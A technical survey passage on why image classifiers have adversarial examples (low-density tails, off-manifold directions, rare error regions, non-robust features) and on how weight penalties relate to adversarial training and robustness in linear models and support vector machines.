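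Every adversarial example against an accurate model lies in a low-probability set of errors, provided that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. If the model's error rate is 1%, its errors have a total probability of 1% by definition. Their closeness to most inputs still needs an explanation.

### Distance in standard deviations

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of an input from the mean is

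$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

If the features are independent, the Mahalanobis distance $d_M$ is the L2 norm of the features' deviations from their means, each divided by that feature's standard deviation. For a single normal class, the log density is a constant minus $d_M^2/2$, so density falls as the distance grows.

In the two-feature example, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05 and the class means are $\pm(1, 0.1)$. The table shows the mean of the positive class moved by 0.2 in three directions.

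| Input | Distance from own class mean | Distance from other class mean | Unpenalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 0 | 4.5 | correct |
| Moved 0.2 against the weights | 4.0 | 2.0 | wrong |
| Moved 0.2 along the weights | 4.0 | 8.2 | correct |
| First feature lowered by 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 | correct |

The successful attack puts the input deep in the tail of its own class, in which only about one input in 3,000 lies 4 or more standard deviations from the mean. The input would not be unusual in the other class, where about 14% of inputs lie at least as far from the mean. Someone who saw the perturbed input without knowing its origin should favour the other class by about 400 to 1. A filter that rejects inputs with low density among all inputs would have to reject roughly one ordinary input in eight to catch it.

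Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analyse the general version of this problem, with two normally distributed classes in any number of dimensions. Their attacker tries to make an input as improbable as possible under its own class, but incurs a penalty that grows with the length of the perturbation. For a fixed total variance, the attacker gains least when the variance is equal in all directions, in which case Mahalanobis distance is L2 distance divided by a constant. Ilyas and colleagues therefore attribute vulnerability in this setting to a mismatch between the two distances.

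### How far a step of 0.5 goes

Whether a small L2 step leads into the tail depends on how widely the data are spread in the direction of the step. Suppose first that an input consisted of 3,072 independent standard normal values, the same number as in a CIFAR-10 image. A typical input would have length 55.4, and log density would have a standard deviation of about 39 across inputs. Moving a typical input 0.5 directly away from the origin would lower its log density by about 28, reducing its density by a factor of about a trillion. That drop in log density is only 0.7 standard deviations, so the moved input would not be unusual.

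Now suppose the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 along one direction. A step of 0.5 in this direction covers 50 standard deviations and lowers the log density by about 1,250, which is 32 times its ordinary variation. No realistic data set would contain such an input.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found a similar contrast in the handwritten digits of MNIST. They constructed two hypothetical sets of errors, each containing everything beyond a flat boundary. The boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most cut off 1% of them, and the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was about 6.6. The boundary perpendicular to a direction of low variance cut off only 0.01%, but the average distance was 0.084, almost 80 times shorter.

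### Weights that the data leave undetermined

Training chooses weights by their effect on the loss at the training inputs. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, a weight of 2 in that direction changes their scores by about 0.02. The empirical risk therefore hardly depends on this weight, but perturbing an input by 0.5 along the same direction changes its score by 1.

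In the extreme case, the training inputs don't vary in some directions at all. Each step of gradient descent on a linear model's loss adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so the component of the weight vector at right angles to all of those inputs keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the training images span only 100 of 3,072 dimensions, this component has a length of about 0.55. A perturbation of length 0.5 in its direction changes the score by about 0.27, although the component has never affected the score of any training image. An L2 penalty removes the component from a linear model, because the component increases the penalty without improving the fit.

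However, the data can also precisely determine a large weight along a narrow direction. In the unpenalised two-feature model, the attacker exploits such a weight. The tail account is mainly about weights that the data leave undetermined, so how well it explains real attacks depends on which kind of weight they exploit.

### Density tests on photographs

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, but a generative model can estimate it. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) trained such a model, PixelCNN, on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. PixelCNN goes through an image row by row, gives each colour value a probability based on the values before it, and multiplies these probabilities together.

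To judge a new image, Song and colleagues counted how many of the $N$ training images PixelCNN rated no more probable than the new one. If this number is $T$, the p-value of the new image is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

For images from the training distribution, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those of unmodified test images were spread almost evenly, but those of attacked images were not, even though PixelCNN had been given no information about the attacks or the classifier. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 8 brightness steps, the usual L∞ limit. Song and colleagues also observed that attacked images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable, but ranking is more informative because a drop of that size can be ordinary variation in thousands of dimensions.

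They then tried to undo the perturbation's effect with a defence called PixelDefend, which changes each colour value by up to 16 steps to make the image more probable and passes the result to the unmodified classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy without a defence, with PixelDefend, and with a simpler defence that reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image.

| Change to the image, up to 8 steps | No defence | PixelDefend | Fewer colours and smoothing |
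|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 84% |
| Random noise | 87% | 83% | 82% |
| One-step attack | 15% | 46% | 20% |
| Iterated version of the one-step attack | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 80% | 75% |
| Carlini–Wagner, which seeks the smallest change | 0% | 78% | 78% |

PixelDefend worked against the iterated attack while generic smoothing did not help at all, which is the best evidence here that low density contributes to the errors. Against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, smoothing worked almost as well as PixelDefend, even though it does not model density. The perturbations from these two attacks may be so finely adjusted that any change to them makes them ineffective.

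Random noise is a problem for the tail account. It also moved images out of the training distribution according to PixelCNN, and the test detected it especially well, but noise with an L2 length of about 1.1 lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images deviated less conspicuously and were far more harmful. The test seems to reflect the size of a change better than its effect on the classifier. Song and colleagues attribute the small effect of noise to a tendency that many neural networks share.

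They also tried to attack the classifier and PixelDefend together and failed, partly because the gradients vanished. Their failure was weak evidence of security, and other researchers later defeated the defence, as Kindermans and Staats (2022) note in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Kindermans and Staats think the idea behind the defence is sound and the difficulty is learning the distribution of images well enough.

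### Directions off the data surface

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attribute adversarial examples to the number of directions that lead away from the data. They model each class as a $k$-dimensional surface in a $d$-dimensional input space. A robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the surface. The surface has no volume in the input space, but the tube extends in all $d$ dimensions, so a model can be right everywhere on the surface and still be wrong in much of the tube.

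They also calculate how little of the tube the training examples cover. Place training examples on a flat sheet in a regular grid, so that every point of the sheet is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the examples then cover the whole sheet, but their share of the tube's volume is at most

$$\frac{k^{k/2}}{2^k}\cdot\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}$$

where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. For a two-dimensional sheet this simplifies to $\pi/d$, or 0.1% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. For a ten-dimensional sheet, the share is less than one part in 100 billion.

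A model can make errors in the uncovered volume, but it doesn't have to. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own counterexample is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. Suppose two classes lie on parallel flat sheets a distance of 2 apart. An input that has moved 0.5 off its sheet is at least 1.5 from the other one, so the classifier labels it correctly if every point of its own sheet has a training example within 1.41. This condition doesn't depend on $d$, so it still guarantees a correct label when there are more directions off the sheet.

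Random noise also moves an image off the surface. If photographs lay on a 100-dimensional surface, about 97% of the squared length of random noise would come from its component perpendicular to the surface. Noise of length 0.5 would move an image 0.49 off the surface, yet noise of this length almost never changes a prediction.

### Curves with a known surface

Nobody can check whether a perturbed photograph is still on the data surface. Kindermans and Staats avoided this problem by generating their own images, which were 60 by 60 pixel drawings of curves. A classifier had to decide whether the curve in each image crosses itself. In their SineNet data set, a formula with 1,200 hidden numbers determines each curve, so changing those numbers gives another valid drawing, whose correct label a program can compute. If the pixels are changed directly, the result is almost never an image that the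 formula could have produced.

A standard image network was trained on 66 million drawings, each used only once, so overfitting is unlikely to explain any errors that remain. The table shows the results.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified drawings | 98.75% |
| Attack on the pixels, L2 length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Most effective attack on the hidden numbers | 94.8% |
| Same pixel attack, after training with random noise | 92.84% |

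The pixel attack changed each pixel by about 0.0025 on average, less than one brightness step. It fooled the network even on curves that obviously cross themselves. The network's ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard drawings, where a tiny change to the hidden numbers would change the correct label. These made up 53% of misclassified drawings, compared with 6% of all drawings. The attack on the hidden numbers also tended to find hard drawings.

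The gap between 12.86% and 94.8% is strong evidence that most of this network's adversarial examples lie off the surface. The sizes of the two attacks can't be matched because the attacks change different quantities, but Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of change to the hidden numbers and reported the most damaging. Larger changes did not keep lowering accuracy, because they often changed the correct label, which the program then updated, or made the drawing easier to classify.

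The noise experiment was meant to bring the attacked images into the training distribution. Its random noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the attack's 0.15, so the attack's length was well within the range the network had seen. Training with this noise prevented about 92% of the errors under attack. But the attack still did much more damage to this network than random noise of the same length. Kindermans and Staats note that the two are equally likely under the training noise, so low probability can't explain the difference.

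Ford and colleagues found that training with noise was less effective on photographs. Kindermans and Staats suggest that this is because photographs come with less data and less certain labels, and because the volume around the surface grows quickly with the number of pixels. When they doubled the width and height of the drawings and the length of the attack, accuracy after noise training fell from 92.84% to 88.52%.

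### Rare errors on the surface

The oldest version of the tail account concerns regions of error that are rarely sampled, rather than regions where the data has low density. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A test set would then almost never contain an adversarial example, but virtually every test input would have one very close to it. They said they did not know how often such inputs appear.

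Tanay and Griffin constructed a classifier that fits the analogy. It correctly labels a real number as positive or negative unless the number is rational. A randomly chosen real number is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier almost surely passes any random test, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every input. They asked why a network would learn such a strange rule and how these pockets of error would form.

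Taken literally, the analogy fails for any network whose score varies continuously with its input. If the score at an input is clearly on the correct side of the decision threshold, it stays there throughout some small ball around the input, so errors can't be arbitrarily close. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, also reject the analogy. The weaker claim that errors are rare and fairly close could still be true.

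Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this weaker claim on a problem with no low-density regions among its inputs. The two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and inputs are spread evenly over each sphere. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, so its error rate on the inner sphere was below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

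They then ran PGD again but moved the input back onto its sphere after each step. The attack still found errors, at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. These errors were on the data surface and had the same density as every other input in their class. Of the four meanings of "tail", only membership in a rare error region applies to them.

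A simpler network shows how such errors can arise. Up to a rotation of the input, it computes $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2$ with 500 learned coefficients $\alpha_i$ and assigns the input to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if every coefficient lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1.

Suppose instead that half of the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so all of them are wrong. On the inner sphere, the squared values $x_i^2$ add up to 1 and are usually spread fairly evenly over the coordinates, so their weighted sum is near the average coefficient, 0.8. The network is wrong on fewer than one random input in a trillion. An attacker can raise the weighted sum to 1 by shifting squared length to the coordinates with coefficient 1.2 until they hold three quarters of it instead of half. This takes a step of about 0.26, while two random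 inputs typically lie 1.41 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues observed this in practice. The network made no errors on 20 million random points after training on a million, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. When they trained it on a fresh sample at every step, all its coefficients were correct and it had no adversarial examples. They also started the network from correct coefficients and trained it on the average loss. The average loss on test data fell, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

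For a typical input, the errors in many coefficients cancel, so the average loss only weakly constrains any single coefficient. This is one answer to Tanay and Griffin's question about mechanism.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* questions whether the geometry of spheres alone explains practical adversarial examples, since real data may lie near a structured, low-dimensional surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that Gilmer and colleagues' training points covered the spheres only sparsely. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, with only one dimension perpendicular to it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own analysis deals with errors just off a surface that the model already classifies perfectly. The attack on spheres also found no errors below 100 dimensions, although it may have missed some.

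Gal and Smith discuss an apparent conflict between the spheres and earlier work that detected adversarial digits by their low density. They prove that an idealised model has no adversarial examples, in regions of high or low density, if its output is unaffected by every transformation that leaves the data distribution unchanged and its confidence is low far from its training data. For the spheres, a model whose output is unaffected by rotation would need only one training point from each class. Gilmer and colleagues' networks did not have this property built in, so they had to learn it from examples. In experiments on synthetic digits with a known density, Gal and Smith found that adversarial images did lie off the data surface.

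### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations exploit arbitrary behaviour of the model or real regularities in the data. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

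| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Reduced ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. If they had affected only the network they were designed to fool, the new network would have learned nothing useful about ordinary cats from them. Ilyas and colleagues call these shared patterns non-robust features, because they predict the label in ordinary data but a small perturbation can reverse them. The second feature in the two-feature example behaves the same way.

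The version with fixed targets is more convincing than the one with random targets, despite its lower accuracy. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. With random targets, some visible features might by chance still help to predict the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small amount of accuracy from such features.

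They also used the relabelled images to study why an adversarial example for one network often fools another. They trained five network designs on these images, and the original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that reached higher test accuracy. One would expect this if different networks rely on the same non-robust features.

The result doesn't rule out other kinds of adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network, don't transfer to others, and can't be used to train a new network to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Undetermined weights could produce such bugs, but the relabelled images show that attacks can also exploit what a model has correctly learned.

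A perturbed image of a dog can still be improbable among all images because it combines the shape of a dog with fine patterns typical of cats. Both are common, but they rarely occur together. This would reconcile the relabelling experiment with the low p-values that Song and colleagues measured.

### Whether tail position is necessary or sufficient

A model can still classify a low-density input correctly. In the two-feature example, moving the class mean by 0.2 along the weights puts it as deep in the tail of its own class as the successful attack does. The moved point is more than 8 standard deviations from the other class, so its density among all inputs is far lower than that of the attacked input. Yet the unpenalised model's score for the correct class rises from 0.83 to 2.17. Inputs that random noise moves off the data surface can also be classified correctly.

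A misclassified input also need not have low density or lie off the data surface, because the errors on the concentric spheres have ordinary density and lie on the surface. Lying in an error region is both necessary and sufficient for misclassification, but only because it means that the model misclassifies the input.

The spread of the data still matters because it influences the weights learned in training. A direction in which the data vary little may receive a large weight because the data barely constrain that weight, or because the direction separates the classes well. More data can correct the weight only in the first case.

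## When a penalty amounts to protection

An L2 penalty discourages large weights, whether the data barely constrain them or determine them precisely. In linear regression, we can calculate how much shrinking the weights protects against an attacker, because the worst loss over the allowed perturbations has a simple formula that contains the norm of the weights.

### The worst squared error within the budget

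Suppose a linear model predicts $w\cdot x$ and misses the label by the residual $r = y - w\cdot x$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the residual to $r - w\cdot\delta$. As with the distance to a flat boundary, $w\cdot\delta$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ and $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The squared error is largest when the change pushes the residual farther from zero:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \bigl(y - w\cdot(x+\delta)\bigr)^2 = \bigl(|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|_2\bigr)^2$$

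If the residual is 0.5, the weights have norm 3 and the budget is 0.1, the worst residual is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.8$. The squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64.

Expanding the square and averaging over the training set gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|w\|_2\cdot\frac1n\sum_i |r_i| \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The first term is the empirical risk and the last is a ridge penalty with $\lambda = \varepsilon^2$. The middle term multiplies the norm of the weights by the average size of the residuals, so it is not a penalty on the weights alone. In the example, the three terms are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.09.

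A ridge penalty without the middle term has the same effect as random noise. In the two-feature example, adding independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ to every input value gives an expected squared error of $r^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2 = 0.34$, well below the 0.64 that the attacker causes. For an input of 3,072 numbers, this noise is typically 55 times as long as the attacker's perturbation.

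The middle term can still act like a penalty. In the earlier one-weight example, where least squares gave a slope of 2, the average absolute residual is exactly 1 for every slope between 1.5 and 2.5. Minimising the worst-case loss then gives

$$w = \frac{5 - \varepsilon}{2.5 + \varepsilon^2}$$

for budgets up to about 0.6. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the slope is 1.64, which ridge regression would produce at $\lambda = 0.56$. More than half of this shrinkage comes from the middle term, since $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.25.

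### Dual norms and classification losses

If we measure the perturbation by another norm, the norm of the weights changes too. The dual norm of $w$ is the largest change in the score that a perturbation of length 1 can cause:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

The L2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the L∞ norm is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who may change every input by up to 1 can shift the score by $|w_j|$ through each input $j$. The dual of the L1 norm is the L∞ norm, because an attacker under an L1 limit does best by putting the whole change into the input whose weight has the largest absolute value. For the weights $(3, -4)$, a perturbation of size 0.1 changes the score by up to 0.5 under an L2 limit, 0.7 under an L∞ limit and 0.4 under an L1 limit.

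Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a general version for convex losses. Perturbations within the budget can move the score anywhere in an interval around $w\cdot x$, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. For a classification loss $\ell$ that falls as the correct class's score rises, the worst end is always the lower one:

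$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\bigr) = \ell\bigl(y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)$$

The worst-case loss under a small L2 perturbation has the weight norm inside the loss, whereas regularised ERM adds it outside. Take the hinge loss with $\|w\|_2 = 3$ and perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An example with $y(w\cdot x+b) = 1.2$ has a loss of 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it, so shrinking the norm can reduce its worst-case loss. An example at 2 has no loss either way, so it adds no incentive to shrink the weights. An ordinary penalty adds the same incentive however well the model fits.

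### A budget shared by the whole training set

For support vector machines, a norm penalty outside the loss is exactly equivalent to a different kind of attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let the attacker move all the training inputs, subject to a limit $c$ on the sum of the distances. If no flat boundary separates the training classes, then for every $w$ and $b$

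$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2 \le c}\; \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\bigr) = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr) + c\,\|w\|_2$$

The proof bounds the left side from above and below. Moving example $i$ by $\|\delta_i\|_2$ raises its hinge loss by at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta_i\|_2$, so the total rises by at most $c\|w\|_2$. To reach this bound, the attacker needs an example whose loss rises as soon as it moves. Since the classes aren't separable, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, and the attacker can use the whole budget on it. The same argument works for other norms, with the dual norm in the penalty.

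The theorem's attacker has a single budget shared across all the inputs and can use it all on one of them, rather than a small limit on the change to each. With weights of norm 2 and four examples whose values of $y(w\cdot x+b)$ are 3, 2, 1.5 and $-0.5$, the total hinge loss is 1.5, all from the last example. An attacker with a shared budget of 1 raises the total to 3.5 by moving that example farther to the wrong side. An attacker who can move each example by 0.25 raises it only to 2. Neither attack changes a prediction, because the last example was already misclassified and the other three remain correctly classified.

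The penalty does give some protection against separate attacks on each input. An attacker who can move each of $n$ examples by up to $\varepsilon$ moves them by at most $n\varepsilon$ in total. Dividing by $n$, the average hinge loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ is at least the average worst-case hinge loss. This worst-case average is in turn at least the share of training examples that the attacker could cause to be misclassified. The upper bound holds even if the classes are separable, but it is useful only if $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ is well below 1, which requires the margin to be wide compared with $\varepsilon$.

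The standard support vector machine penalises the squared norm instead. Xu and colleagues note that the two versions have the same solutions after adjusting the constant. Setting the gradients equal shows that a squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ corresponds to an average budget of $c/n = 2\lambda\|w\|_2$, where $w$ is the fitted weight vector. If $\lambda = 0.01$ produces weights of norm 3, the budget is 0.06 per example. Because the budget depends on $w$, one can calculate it only after fitting the model.

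Xu and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why support vector machines generalise. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, pairing each test example with a nearby training example that has the same label. The penalty bounds the extra loss caused by the distance between paired examples. As the data grow, the share of test examples with no such partner within any fixed distance goes to zero. However, the proof divides the input space into small cells, so, like the earlier cell-based bound, it requires unattainably large samples for images.

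### From a transport budget to a norm penalty

A shared budget is closely related to the transport distance between distributions, since moving $n$ training examples by a total of $c$ produces a distribution at a transport distance of at most $c/n$. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation trains against every distribution within a given transport distance $\rho$ of the training data. For the hinge loss, with labels fixed and inputs free to go anywhere, the worst expected loss is

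$$\frac1n\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\,1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr) + \rho\,\|w\|_2$$

If the attacker can move inputs by an average distance of at most $\rho$, the expected loss can rise by at most $\rho\|w\|_2$, because the loss changes by at most $\|w\|_2$ per unit of distance. The attacker can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a tiny fraction $\eta$ of the probability a distance $\rho/\eta$ in the direction that increases the loss. Over such a long distance, any slack that a correctly classified example had at the start hardly matters, so the result holds even if the classes are separable. But the attack requires moving a few inputs enormous distances, which is impossible for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

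For the squared loss, the matching result measures transport by the root mean square of the distances instead of their average. If the root-mean-square residual is $s$, the worst case over all distributions within a distance $\rho$ is

$$s + \rho\,\|w\|_2$$

The attacker achieves it by moving each input in proportion to its own residual, which enlarges all the residuals by the same factor. With $s = 0.5$, $\|w\|_2 = 3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this again gives 0.8. An attacker with a separate budget for each input usually does less damage, because the average absolute residual in the middle term is smaller than $s$ unless all residuals have the same absolute value.

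Minimising $s + \rho\|w\|_2$ gives the same weights as ridge regression at $\lambda = \rho s/\|w\|_2$, if $s$ and $w$ are both nonzero at the solution. If the distance between inputs is measured in the L∞ norm instead, the penalty becomes $\rho\|w\|_1$ and the method is the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso whose appropriate penalty strength does not depend on how noisy the labels are.

### When adversarial training matches an older method

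Adversarial training gives every input its own budget $\varepsilon$, so the objective for linear regression is the average of $(|r_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$. Ribeiro and colleagues compare its solutions with those of familiar methods. A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways, and the minimum-norm interpolating solution is the exact fit with the smallest weights. They prove that this solution minimises the adversarial training objective if and only if the budget is at most a threshold $\bar\varepsilon$, computable from the training data.

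One training example shows why a positive budget $\varepsilon$ can still lead to an exact fit. Suppose the input $x$ has length 1 and label 1, and the weights are $w = ax$. The worst residual is $|1 - a| + \varepsilon|a|$. As $a$ increases from 0 to 1, the first term falls at rate 1 and the second rises at rate $\varepsilon$, so the minimum is at $a = 1$, an exact fit, for any budget below 1 and at $a = 0$ for any budget above 1. Ridge regression would instead give $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which approaches an exact fit gradually as the penalty weakens. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues observed the same abrupt change in training error at the threshold they had calculated.

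For L2 budgets below the threshold, adversarial training therefore gives the same solution as ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss from zero weights, because both find the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. Any robustness the model has comes from that small norm. As features are added, the threshold typically rises relative to the length of the inputs, so extra features can make the exact fit more robust in these models.

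Larger budgets can lead to ridge regression or the lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that the labels are non-negative, that each input variable averages zero over the training set, and that the fitted weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its label in absolute value. Every residual is then non-negative, and the average residual equals the average label. Since that average is constant, the middle term is a constant multiple of $\|w\|_*$, and the whole objective is the empirical risk plus a function that grows with the norm. For some penalty strength, its solution is a ridge solution under L2 attacks and a lasso solution under L∞ attacks.

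These conditions are restrictive, but the agreement holds approximately under weaker ones, such as input variables distributed symmetrically around zero. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the lasso and L∞ adversarial training produced almost identical weights across the range of penalties. L2 adversarial training resembled ridge regression until the budget became large, and then it set all the weights to zero. In the one-weight example, the weight becomes zero at $\varepsilon = 1.67$.

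### The wrong norm

A penalty on one norm may give little protection against an attack limited by another. For inputs of 3,072 numbers, a weight vector with a single non-zero weight and one with evenly spread weights can both have an L2 norm of 1. Both then incur the same L2 penalty, and an L2 attack of a given size can change either model's score by the same amount. But an attacker who may change every input number by 8 brightness steps, or 0.031, can change the first model's score by 0.031 and the second's by 1.74.

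Ribeiro and colleagues find the same mismatch when an L∞ attack targets the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. Their bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features, so adding features can make the model less robust to these attacks.

Galloway and colleagues also compared L1 and L2 penalties on handwritten 3s and 7s, under the attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.25. Both penalties had the same coefficient and gave about 4% error on ordinary images, but the error rate under attack was 43% with the L1 penalty and 64% with the L2 penalty. This difference is in the expected direction, because the L1 norm is the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

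In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) give an exact analysis of the choice of norm for linear classifiers. They add a penalty to adversarial training and let the number of examples and the input dimension grow at a fixed ratio. The input coordinates are independent and standard normal, and the labels follow an unknown linear rule with some noise. In this limit, clean error depends only on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. The additional error under attack also depends on $\varepsilon\|w\|_*/\|w\|_2$, the L2 distance from the decision boundary within which the attacker can change a prediction.

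For L2 attacks that distance is always $\varepsilon$, so the penalty can improve robustness only by improving the angle. For L∞ attacks the distance is smaller when a few weights dominate, which an L1 penalty encourages. Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that penalising the dual norm can significantly improve both accuracy and robustness, and that when data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as perturbations grow. Every model they compared was also adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show that the right penalty could replace adversarial training. The assumption of equal variance in every direction also excludes problems like the two-feature one, where the most accurate L2-penalised model was the most fragile.

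### A strength chosen for another purpose

Even with the right norm, the penalty may have the wrong strength. In the two-feature example, choosing $\lambda$ to minimise clean error would give no penalty. The Bayesian choice of $\lambda$ depends on the noise in the labels and the number of training examples, neither of which affects an attacker's budget.

Ribeiro and colleagues' guarantee for the lasso similarly requires a penalty proportional to the noise in the labels, but their guarantee for L∞ adversarial training requires a budget that doesn't depend on the size of the noise. Both guarantees concern prediction error on unperturbed inputs. In tests under attack, the best training budget did not always equal the test budget.

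Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty from what one knows about the disturbance. If the disturbance's total size is uncertain, the right coefficient in their model is the expected total size. One could also split the training data in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and study how they differ. But this would estimate natural variation, which an attacker's disturbance need not resemble.

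### Scaling the loss or shifting it

Shrinking a linear classifier's weights and intercept together moves no boundary, so Galloway and colleagues describe a penalty by its effect on the loss, and do the same for adversarial training. Let $d$ be an example's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the example is misclassified. The logistic loss is

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-\|w\|_2\, d}\bigr)$$

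and under an L2 attack $d$ becomes $d - \varepsilon$. A penalty reduces $\|w\|_2$, which stretches the loss curve so that examples far from the boundary also contribute. Adversarial training shifts all the examples towards the wrong side by $\varepsilon$. Both affect which boundary has the lowest loss, but by different routes.

For two equally large classes, zero weights minimise the worst-case logistic loss once the shift $\varepsilon$ reaches half the distance between the class means. If the attacker can change every pixel separately, this threshold is half the largest difference between the class means in any one pixel, which is at most 0.5 for brightness values between 0 and 1. This is probably why Galloway and colleagues found that training became unstable and failed when they raised the allowed shift from 0.25 to 0.5. They consider weight decay the sounder method because a very strong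 penalty leads to underfitting but not to instability.

Below that limit, adversarial training did better against the attack used in training. At 0.25, the adversarially trained model misclassified 29% of attacked 3s and 7s, compared with 64% for the L2 penalty. Both had about 4% clean error. A much stronger L1 penalty reduced the rate to 25%. However, setting a few well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, while models with L2 weight decay were reasonably robust to both attacks.

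### Weight decay on digits and photographs

Szegedy and colleagues found that their linear digit classifiers became less accurate as the penalty grew. They also measured the average change needed to make each classifier misclassify every training image. The table converts their per-pixel figures to L2 length by multiplying by 28, the square root of the number of pixels.

| Penalty strength | Test error | Average change per pixel | L2 length |
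|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

The first increase in the penalty seems worthwhile, since it makes the perturbations 60% longer and lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The second makes them another 40% longer but more than doubles the test error. Even with the strongest penalty, the search found a successful perturbation for every image.

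Szegedy and colleagues also tested each model on the images altered to fool the others. The model with the strongest penalty misclassified 22.7% of the images made for the model with the weakest, barely above its ordinary training error of 21.2%. The model with the weakest penalty misclassified 71.9% of the images made for the model with the strongest, but those images had been changed more, which may account for much of the difference. The penalty therefore protected well against perturbations designed for a more fragile model, but not against those designed for the penalised model itself.

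Galloway and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs with and without weight decay. Under PGD attacks that changed each colour value by fewer than 16 brightness steps, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, and by 6.8 at most. Under larger changes, the network without weight decay did better, but its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

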